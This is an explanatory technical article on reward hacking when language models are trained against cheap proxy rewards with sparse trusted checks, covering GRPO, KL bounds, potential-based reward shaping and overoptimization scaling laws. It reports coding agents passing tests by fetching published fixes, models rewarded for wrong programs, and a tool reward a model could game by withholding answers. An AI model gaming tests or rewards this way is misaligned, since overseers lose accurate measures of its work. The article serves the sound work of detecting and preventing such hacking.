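# How Much Sparse Trusted Feedback Keeps a Dense Untrusted Reward Proxy Honest

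## The cheap score and the trusted check

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task several times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Every attempt needs a score, but the judgment people trust (an expert's reading, a complete set of tests, a known answer) usually costs too much to obtain that often. Developers therefore train on a cheap substitute. The model can then raise the cheap score without getting better at the task, and sometimes while getting worse at it. Developers who can afford only a little trusted judgment have to decide where to apply it and how to use the results, and both choices affect how much they need.

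Suppose a coding model writes a program for each task, and three quick tests run the program on one input each. The program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise. A full suite of about a hundred tests also exists, but running it on every attempt would take too much compute. One task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. An incorrect program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry. This works for 3, 8, 5 but fails for 7, 7, 4, where it returns 7 instead of 4. If none of the quick tests has a repeated maximum, the incorrect program earns full reward every time the model writes it.

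### Terms

A *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The *proxy* is the easily computed score that training optimizes. In this example it is the three quick tests, but it is often a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict human ratings. The *trusted check* is the judgment that developers take as the standard of success, and it is harder to obtain. Here it is the full test suite. To evaluate an experiment, researchers also need a measure of the true objective, called the *gold reward*, which often comes from a large reward model or a stronger language model. A *hack* is an output that passes the proxy but fails the trusted check. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training when the proxy score still rises while the gold reward falls.

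Papers use the word "hack" differently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses "reward hacking" only for active exploitation, such as fetching the published fix from the internet, and treats gaps in the tests as a more ordinary kind of error. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a small testbed for studying the problem, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. The broad definition fits the running example better, because the quick tests give the careless program and a deliberately rigged one the same reward, and the full suite rejects both.

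*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses this in symbols for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the output. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy writes a correct program and $p_H$ the probability that it writes a hack, meaning an incorrect program that the proxy accepts. If the proxy also accepts every correct program, the average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, regardless of how that total is split between the two. Suppose training takes $p_G$ from 50% to 45% and $p_H$ from 10% to 35%. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the model writes correct programs less often.

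### How a reward changes a policy

A reward acts on a policy through comparison. The common method for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an output should do. GRPO drops that network, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, and uses the other outputs for the same prompt as the yardstick. The policy samples a group of outputs, the proxy scores them, and each output $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets an *advantage*:

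$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule keeps each step small. Here is a group of four programs for the second-largest-number task, scored first by the quick tests and then by the full suite.

| Program | Quick tests | Advantage | Full suite | Advantage |
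|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Returns second-to-last entry | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Returns the largest number | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Crashes | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the quick tests, training reinforces the hack exactly as strongly as the correct program. A single trusted verdict on the second program would give the values in the right-hand columns. It would change all four advantages because they share a mean and a standard deviation.

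The normalization can also amplify rare hacks. When only one program in a group of $K$ passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of four and 2.65 in a group of eight. On a hard task where the model rarely finds a real solution, a lone hack gets the largest push the method can give. If every output in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out. Once hacks fill the group, the quick tests on that task no longer reinforce them, but they don't push the policy away from them either.

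### How far a policy has moved

Researchers measure the distance between a trained policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the *KL divergence*, the average over the trained policy's outputs of the log of how much more likely each output has become:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If training raises the share of passing programs from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as expected proxy reward minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty slows all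 movement away from the starting model, whether or not the new outputs are hacks, so it can hold back correct programs as well.

A second way to optimize against a proxy leaves the model's parameters alone. *Best-of-n selection* draws $n$ outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for how far this moves the policy is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

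The formula for the divergence follows from ranking outputs by score. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of $n$ draws it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ there, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 5.91 for $n = 1000$.

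Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each output is improbable, so that the $n$ draws rarely repeat, and when no two outputs tie on score. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, and the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ gets. The quick tests impose a similar limit, because once one of the $n$ programs passes, no further draw can score higher. If ties break at random, selection also does not change the proportion of hacks among passing programs. Gradient training can change it, because raising the probability of one program tends to raise the probability of similar ones.

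### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

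A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

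That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the second proxy and 1 in true reward, while one that cleans the attic nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing earns 0.9 from both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved the general result: when all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Language models are randomized policies, so practically every proxy for them is hackable in this sense. This means that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may not make it.

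*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. For the coding model, this means comparing the model before training with the model that passes the quick tests as often as possible.

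Whether training teaches a model to exploit weak tests seems to vary considerably. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a setup very close to the running example, using MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. Its original tests number about 3 per task, and an extension supplies about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 400 steps, once on each set of tests. The weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks the model trained on the weak tests ended only 0.20 points behind the other. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs was also no higher at the end than in the first steps, which suggests that the model never learned to exploit the weak tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a worse outcome, in which accuracy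 on the test set dropped suddenly midway through training after problems with weak tests were mixed in. That comparison is looser, since the added problems may have differed in other ways, but it is reason enough not to treat Zhang's result as a general reassurance.

The strength of the policy also matters, because a stronger policy may find ways to pass a test suite wrongly that a weaker one misses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests of 49 real software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

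### A case from 2026

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team trained a coding agent to fix reported problems in real software repositories. The agent edits the code and earns a reward if the final state of the repository passes the tests. Some agents looked up the original fix online or in leaked metadata. As training went on, the pass rate stayed high, but the share of passes achieved without these shortcuts fell sharply.

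The team then trained with a monitor that read each attempt's full record of commands, file edits and network accesses, and cut the reward where it found a suspicious pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such repository problems, the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 36.49% to 64.98%, and the share that passed with one fell from 41.35% to 0.70%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 78% to 66%, so anyone choosing between the two models by test results would have picked the one trained without the monitor, which took more flagged shortcuts.

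Two things limit what these figures show. First, the same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes counted as clean, so a shortcut it could not detect would look like an improvement. Second, a copied fix may be good code that would also pass a fuller test suite, so the trusted check in this case had to examine how the agent reached its answer.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The Qwen agent's tests covered every attempt, and many researchers would still call that reward sparse. The word has three uses.

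In the older sense, a reward is sparse in time if it arrives only at the end of an episode, after many steps. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* draws the matching distinction between outcome supervision, which scores the finished output, and process supervision, which scores intermediate steps. The coding model's quick tests are sparse in time but dense across outputs.

Trusted labels can also be sparse across outputs. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies a setup in which weak tests score every program and a strong verifier checks a fraction of those that pass. Each trusted verdict covers only one program, so checking another takes as much work again.

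Labels can also be sparse across problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), developers obtain the true answers to some problems and train on the rest with answers inferred from the model's own outputs. Once they have the true answer to a math problem, they can grade every later attempt at it with almost no extra work. A budget of 1,000 labels might therefore cover 1,000 programs in one setting and every attempt at 1,000 problems in the other.

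### Detecting exploitation and preventing it

Moya and colleagues proved that some trusted feedback is necessary. Their proof compares two worlds with the same quick tests and the same training run. In one, every accepted program is correct, while in the other a third of them are hacks. The training record, which includes the prompts, programs, rewards and gradients, has the same distribution in both worlds, so an alarm that relies only on the record goes off equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction computed from the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct programs. The proof assumes that nothing outside the quick tests gives information about correctness. A reviewer who can read code has outside knowledge, as the Qwen Team's monitor did with its list of suspicious patterns, but that knowledge can also be wrong.

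Detecting hacks takes less feedback than preventing them. Suppose developers run the full suite on a random 5% of the programs that pass the quick tests. Over a few thousand passing programs, this gives a decent estimate of how many are hacks, and the developers can stop the run if the number climbs. Now suppose they also set the reward to 0 for each hack they catch. They still miss 19 hacks in 20, so a hack receives an average reward of 0.95, compared with 1 for a correct program and 0 for an honest failure. Training will keep reinforcing hacks almost as strongly as before, unless the developers find a better way to choose which outputs to check or give each verdict more weight.

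There are five main ways to spend a trusted label:

- Developers can use it to train the proxy beforehand. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) treats this as a selection problem: with a budget of $B$ labels, which $B$ situations should people label so that the policy trained on the resulting reward model earns the most true reward?
- They can use it to watch a run, as in the 5% example, and leave the rewards alone. The verdicts then inform decisions about when to stop and which saved version of the model to keep.
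- They can update the proxy during training, with labels on what the policy produces now. Labels from before the run may say little about such outputs, because the starting policy hardly ever produced them.
- They can supply true rewards on some problems and leave the proxy in charge of the others. This works best where one answer grades many attempts, and it relies on the policy carrying over what it learns there to the problems without answers.
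- They can audit outputs that the proxy has accepted and correct the reward of those that fail. Outputs that the proxy rejects need no audit for this purpose, since a hack is by definition something the proxy let through.

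## Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Each of those five methods uses trusted labels to find or fix the proxy's mistakes. Developers can also keep the trusted outcome as the objective and add the proxy only as guidance along the way, in a form that keeps its mistakes from changing which policy is best. Researchers call such added guidance *reward shaping*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which forms of it leave the best policy unchanged.

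### A bonus that changes the best policy

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to state B. From B it can return to A or go on to a goal worth 4, which ends the episode. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ = 0.9 for every step of delay, so going straight to the goal from A is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

To help the agent find the goal, its developers add a bonus of 1 each time it enters B. Finishing is now worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But an agent that cycles between A and B collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Cycling is worth more than finishing, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

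A smaller bonus would have done no harm here, since cycling is the best policy only when the bonus exceeds about 0.84. But to find that threshold, the developers would need to know the environment's layout and the goal's value, and in a realistic task they know neither.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

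### The theorem and its proof

The remedy is to take back, when the agent leaves a state, the credit it received for getting there. Let Φ be a *potential function*, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, developers add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is.

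If Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere in the example, entering B adds 0.9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 1. One trip around the cycle is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so endless cycling is also worth 0. Finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6, the same as with no bonus.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

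Every potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the episode goes on forever and Φ is bounded, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, developers have to set the potential of its last state to zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy within 0.1 of the optimum stays within 0.1 of it after shaping. Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches the end of the episode.

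The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate. With Φ(B) = −10, entering B adds −9 to the reward and leaving it adds 10. Cycling is still worth 0, and finishing is worth −9 + 0.9 × (4 + 10) = 3.6.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives a converse: any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant can make the agent's best policy worse in some environment. Suppose we add a reward F, and the agent can end an episode from state $s_1$ either directly, which adds $F(s_1, \text{end})$, or through $s_2$, which adds $F(s_1, s_2) + \gamma F(s_2, \text{end})$. If these totals agreed for every pair of states, F would be potential-based, with $\Phi(s) = -F(s, \text{end})$. So if F is not potential-based, the totals differ by some amount $d$ for at least one pair. If the true reward favors the route with the smaller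 total by $d/2$, adding F reverses the agent's choice. For example, the plain bonus for entering B favors the detour through B by 1, so it would mislead an agent whose direct route is better by half a point.

A proxy can serve as the potential Φ. Suppose a coding agent builds its program over several edits, and let Φ be the share of the three quick tests that the current draft passes, with γ = 1. The agent earns a total of 1 as its draft goes from passing none of the tests to passing all of them. When it submits the program, it loses that 1 and is rewarded according to the result of the full test suite. The faulty program for the second-largest number ends up with 0 and a correct program with 1, so the agent gains nothing overall by passing the quick tests with a faulty program.

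### What a good or bad potential does to learning

The theorem is about the optimal policy, which a training run may never reach. With Φ(B) = −10, an untrained agent first learns that it loses 9 points by entering B. If it can also wait at A without losing points, and the run ends before it discovers that going from B to the goal earns 14, it will have learned to avoid B.

A good potential has the opposite effect. Klassen suggests using an estimate of how much reward an optimal agent could still earn from each state. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that the exact value is ideal for assigning credit, because the best action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. In the example, that means Φ(A) = 3.6 and Φ(B) = 4. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and finishing from B earns 4 − 4 = 0, but turning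 back from B earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76. The agent learns of its mistake immediately instead of working it out from later rewards.

Part of the benefit depends on the learning algorithm. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, shows that potential-based shaping does not change an action's advantage over the best available action, since the values of both fall by Φ(s). An algorithm with exact advantages would gain nothing from shaping, but real algorithms have to estimate them from limited experience. In Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, adding a fixed potential has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it because the algorithm has to correct the error.

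Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used this property to train agents with cheap labels. The agents learned simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, where the only true reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A small vision-language model labeled which of two images was closer to the goal, and they trained a preference model on these labels. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, used a preference model directly as the reward, so errors in the labels could teach the agent the wrong task. Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential instead, so wrong labels reduce the gain in learning speed but do not change the optimal policies.

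They also capped the potential at 0.9. The last step subtracts the potential of the state before the goal, so a potential above 1 would give the agent a negative reward when it succeeded. The theorem holds without this cap, but an agent that is still exploring needs it.

Reward shaping sometimes works well without a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for small grid-world puzzles and state that these carry no such guarantee. On one puzzle, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after several rounds of revision. On another, where the agent must cross a gap in a field of lava, a reward function written in a single attempt lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied a lot between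 runs. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates bonuses without finishing the task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that anyone shaping rewards with a language model either use the potential-based form or explain why the task needs something else.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a nonzero potential there can mislead the agent. In the example, one state leads to two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless these potentials are reset to zero, reaching the first goal earns 1000γ and reaching the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the worthless first goal whenever γ is above 10/99,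 or about 0.1.

The potential has to be zero in the final state, so that the last step cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Setting the shaping reward to zero on that step does not help, because the same imbalance can arise between the states just before the two goals. Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to any state where training cuts an episode short, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

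Developers often improve the proxy during training, which changes Φ. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can survive this. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain, the added reward becomes

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

Each subscript marks the step on which the agent reached that state. When the agent leaves B, it loses the potential B had when it arrived. If the training code instead uses the newest potential for both terms, and Φ(B) drops from 1 to 0 while the agent is in B, the agent keeps the 0.9 it received for entering and loses nothing on leaving. The same error can occur with a fixed language model as the scorer, since two calls on the same text may return different numbers. Storing the number from the first call and reusing it prevents the error.

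Advice about actions is harder to fit into the theorem than advice about states. Wiewiora and colleagues extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action, with $F = \gamma\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$. The sum now leaves $-\Phi(s, a)$, which depends on the action the agent is choosing. In B, finishing is truly worth 4, while going back and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. If Φ is 1 for finishing and 0 for going back, the shaped values are 3 and 3.24. An agent that picks the larger number goes back to A, even though the advice favored finishing. To correct this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before choosing.

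Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way around this that Behboudian and colleagues later found to be wrong. The method accepts any advice in the form of a reward and learns a matching action-dependent potential during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent has nothing to add back because the potential starts at zero. But the leftover term contains the potential at the time the agent acts, and by then it is no longer zero. The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they did not reveal the error. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. They proposed dropping the potential and instead pushing the agent's choices toward the advice early in training, then reducing the push to zero.

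### When the outcome is rarely checked

All of this assumes that the true reward arrives in every episode. For the coding agent, that would mean running the full suite on every submission, which developers wanted to avoid.

Developers can instead check each submission with probability $p$ and divide the verdict by $p$. With $p = 0.1$, a correct program earns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 1, while an incorrect program always earns 0. Every policy keeps its expected reward, so the same policies remain optimal and the theorem still covers any shaping added on top. If developers check some kinds of program more often than others, they divide each verdict by the probability for that kind. Every kind must have a nonzero probability, since no weighting can recover the true reward of programs that are never checked.

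The cost is noise. For a program that is certain to succeed, the average squared reward is $p \times (1/p)^2 = 1/p$, so the variance is

$$\frac{1}{p} - 1 = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

It would be zero if every program were checked. If the policy succeeds half the time, checking one program in ten raises the variance of the reward from 0.25 to 4.75, a factor of 19. The last column below gives the chance that a group of eight outputs, as in GRPO, contains no checked output.

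| Share checked | Reward for a checked success | Variance for a certain success | Groups of eight with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 43% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 66% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 92% |

The noise has little effect on the number of trusted checks needed. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1 when every output succeeds, developers need 900 outputs and about 90 checks at $p = 0.1$, or 9,900 outputs and about 99 checks at $p = 0.01$. Checking less often mainly means generating more outputs, so the approach suits tasks in which outputs are much easier to produce than to check.

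Using the proxy's score whenever no trusted check takes place reduces the noise but gives up the guarantee. In the example with states A and B, suppose the agent can also end the episode directly from A with a fake result that the proxy scores at 4 and the trusted check at 0. With this scoring rule, the fake result is worth (1 − $p$) × 4 on average. The honest route is worth 3.6, so faking is the better policy whenever $p$ is below 0.1.

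Shaping cannot repair this, because it subtracts the same Φ(A) from both routes. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimum of whatever reward developers start with, even if that optimum is a hack. Developers can still use the proxy's score as a first guess if they divide the correction by $p$. At $p = 0.1$, a hack would then earn 1 when unchecked and −9 when checked, for an average of 0.

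### Claims of invariance for language models

Several recent methods for training language models cite the 1999 theorem as their justification. In these methods, a state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, and the episode ends when the answer is finished. Grześ's condition requires the finished answer to have a potential of zero, so any score it received along the way must be subtracted at the end.

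When each output in GRPO receives a single total reward, shaping that is exactly potential-based doesn't change the advantages. It adds −Φ(prompt) to every total in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. An added reward that does change the advantages in this setup must therefore break one of the theorem's conditions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, provide a clear example. They trained a reward model to judge how well organized and efficient a chain of reasoning is. Its score $q$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, adjusts the reward for correct answers:

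$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q)$$

Here $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and α is 0.2. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.8 and 1. The paper presents a theorem that this reward has the same optimal policies as $r_v$ alone.

The adjusted reward does not leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose two correct answers have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Under $r_v$ both earn 1, so a policy that gives either answer is optimal. Under the adjusted reward they earn 0.98 and 0.82, so only the first is optimal. The proof defines the potential of a partial response as its quality score, multiplied by 1 if the final answer is correct and by 0 if it isn't. When Zhang, Li and colleagues add up the differences, the score of the finished response remains, and they keep it as the bonus, but that term has to be zero for the best policy to stay the same. Their potential is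 also not a function of the state, because it depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the text so far does not determine.

The adjusted reward still never makes a wrong answer optimal when the model can reliably answer a question correctly, because incorrect answers earn nothing. But when success is uncertain, it can favor a less accurate approach. For example, an approach that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.1 earns 0.738 on average, less than the 0.784 earned by one that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.9. The adjusted reward always lies between 80% and 100% of $r_v$, so the policy that maximizes it must reach at least 80% of the best achievable accuracy.

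Group normalization makes the bonus stronger than α = 0.2 suggests. Suppose all four outputs in a group are correct and their quality scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With $r_v$ alone, every advantage would be zero. With the bonus, the rewards are 0.98, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.82, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. A group with one correct output and three failures would get the same advantages, so training pushes the policy away from the three lower-scored correct outputs as hard as it would from three wrong ones. A smaller α would not change the advantages in this group.

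In the experiments, the method still achieved higher average accuracy over five math benchmarks than training on correctness alone, with 46.0% versus 44.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2% versus 20.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The quality score seems to carry useful information about how to reason. But the theorem does not explain those gains, and it would not protect against a stronger policy learning to write reasoning that merely looks well organized.

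Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more careful claim in *TACO*. They train a model that answers questions about images and can run code, for instance to enlarge part of an image. To measure whether a tool call helped, they ask for the model's answer just before the call and again after it. Each answer scores +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if there is none, and the reward for the tool call is the second score minus the first. They describe this reward as a difference of potentials with γ = 1, but add that under group normalization they treat the theorem as an argument for soundness, not a guarantee for the whole method.

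The caution is justified, because the second score comes from the answer the model settles on after its last tool call and is never subtracted at the end. The model's own reasoning also affects the first score. An attempt that is right both before and after the call gets a tool reward of 0, while one that is wrong before and right after gets 2. A model could therefore raise this reward by holding back the right answer until it has used the tool. Feng and colleagues also switch the tool reward off when a call makes the answer worse. As with the bicycle that earned credit for approaching the goal and lost none for riding away, this reward has no penalty for moving backward, so the penalty has to come from the separate accuracy reward.

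Taking the difference removed one exploit. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, the model could earn more reward by writing its answer early, which raised both scores. Its accuracy climbed fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 67.5% when trained with the sum and 72.0% when trained with the difference. With the difference, responses also became shorter during training, from about 720 to 640 tokens. Feng and colleagues read this as a sign of fewer needless tool calls, so the incentive to hold answers back may have been weak in practice.

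*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shaping reward that meets the conditions. Its model predicts, at each token, how much longer a response will be, on a scale where 0 means finished and −1 means very far from the end. This prediction would serve as the potential. It would be set to zero at the end of the text, the task and the shaping would use the same discount, and the prediction model would stay fixed while the policy trains. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary length penalty, which changes the objective by scoring shorter answers higher. It does not test the shaping reward in reinforcement learning, so whether it speeds up training remains open.

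The potentials cancel only if the shaping rewards are summed with the same discount used to define them. In some experiments, Zhang, Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.997 for the length model, whereas GRPO normally applies no discount to the task reward. If the shaping rewards were also summed without a discount, each intermediate state $s$ would leave behind $-0.003\,\Phi(s)$, which is positive because Φ is negative. With accurate predictions, a 2,000-token answer would collect about 3 points more than a 1,000-token answer to the same prompt, while a correct answer earns only 1. A signal meant to mark progress toward the end of an answer would therefore mostly reward the model for making the answer longer.

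*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately varies the discount. It divides a model's reasoning into segments, estimates the potential after each one, and applies a discount that depends on the segment's length, to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress. If the reward for the final answer has no matching discount, each segment adds a penalty of $(1 - \gamma_k)\,\Phi$, where $\gamma_k$ is the discount for that segment. This makes brevity part of the objective, and the theorem no longer applies, though it may be a sensible way to save computation.

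Developers can use their training logs to test a claim that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They take several finished outputs for the same prompt and sum the added reward each one received, using the same discount as for the task reward. For a fixed potential that depends only on the text so far, the totals are identical. If they differ, the added reward favors some outputs over others, and a policy can learn to exploit the difference.

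## How far a proxy can be optimized for a given number of trusted labels

Reward shaping still needs a trusted outcome for at least some outputs. Developers who train a policy on a reward model often have none once that training starts. They use all their trusted labels beforehand to train the reward model to predict what people prefer, then optimize the policy against its scores alone. How long the gold reward keeps rising before overoptimization sets in depends on the quality of the reward model, and so partly on how many labels it was trained on.

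Most of these labels are *comparisons*. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score.

### A large model in place of people

To find where the gold reward peaks, researchers have to measure it at many points in many runs, which would take more human judgments than they can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

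One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 selection returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about the swirling air in a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on a single prompt are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

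Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in average gold reward. For best-of-n selection, the results fit

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning they fit

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In the first formula, α is the initial slope, the gold reward the policy gains per unit of $d$ before the second term matters. In the second, α is the gain at $d = 1$. The second formula can't hold for very small $d$, because its initial slope would be infinite. In both formulas, β sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain.

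Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at four times that divergence, 25 nats. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

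Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy score. Such noise lowers α but can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and therefore β, mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while in reinforcement learning a single α fitted proxies of every size.

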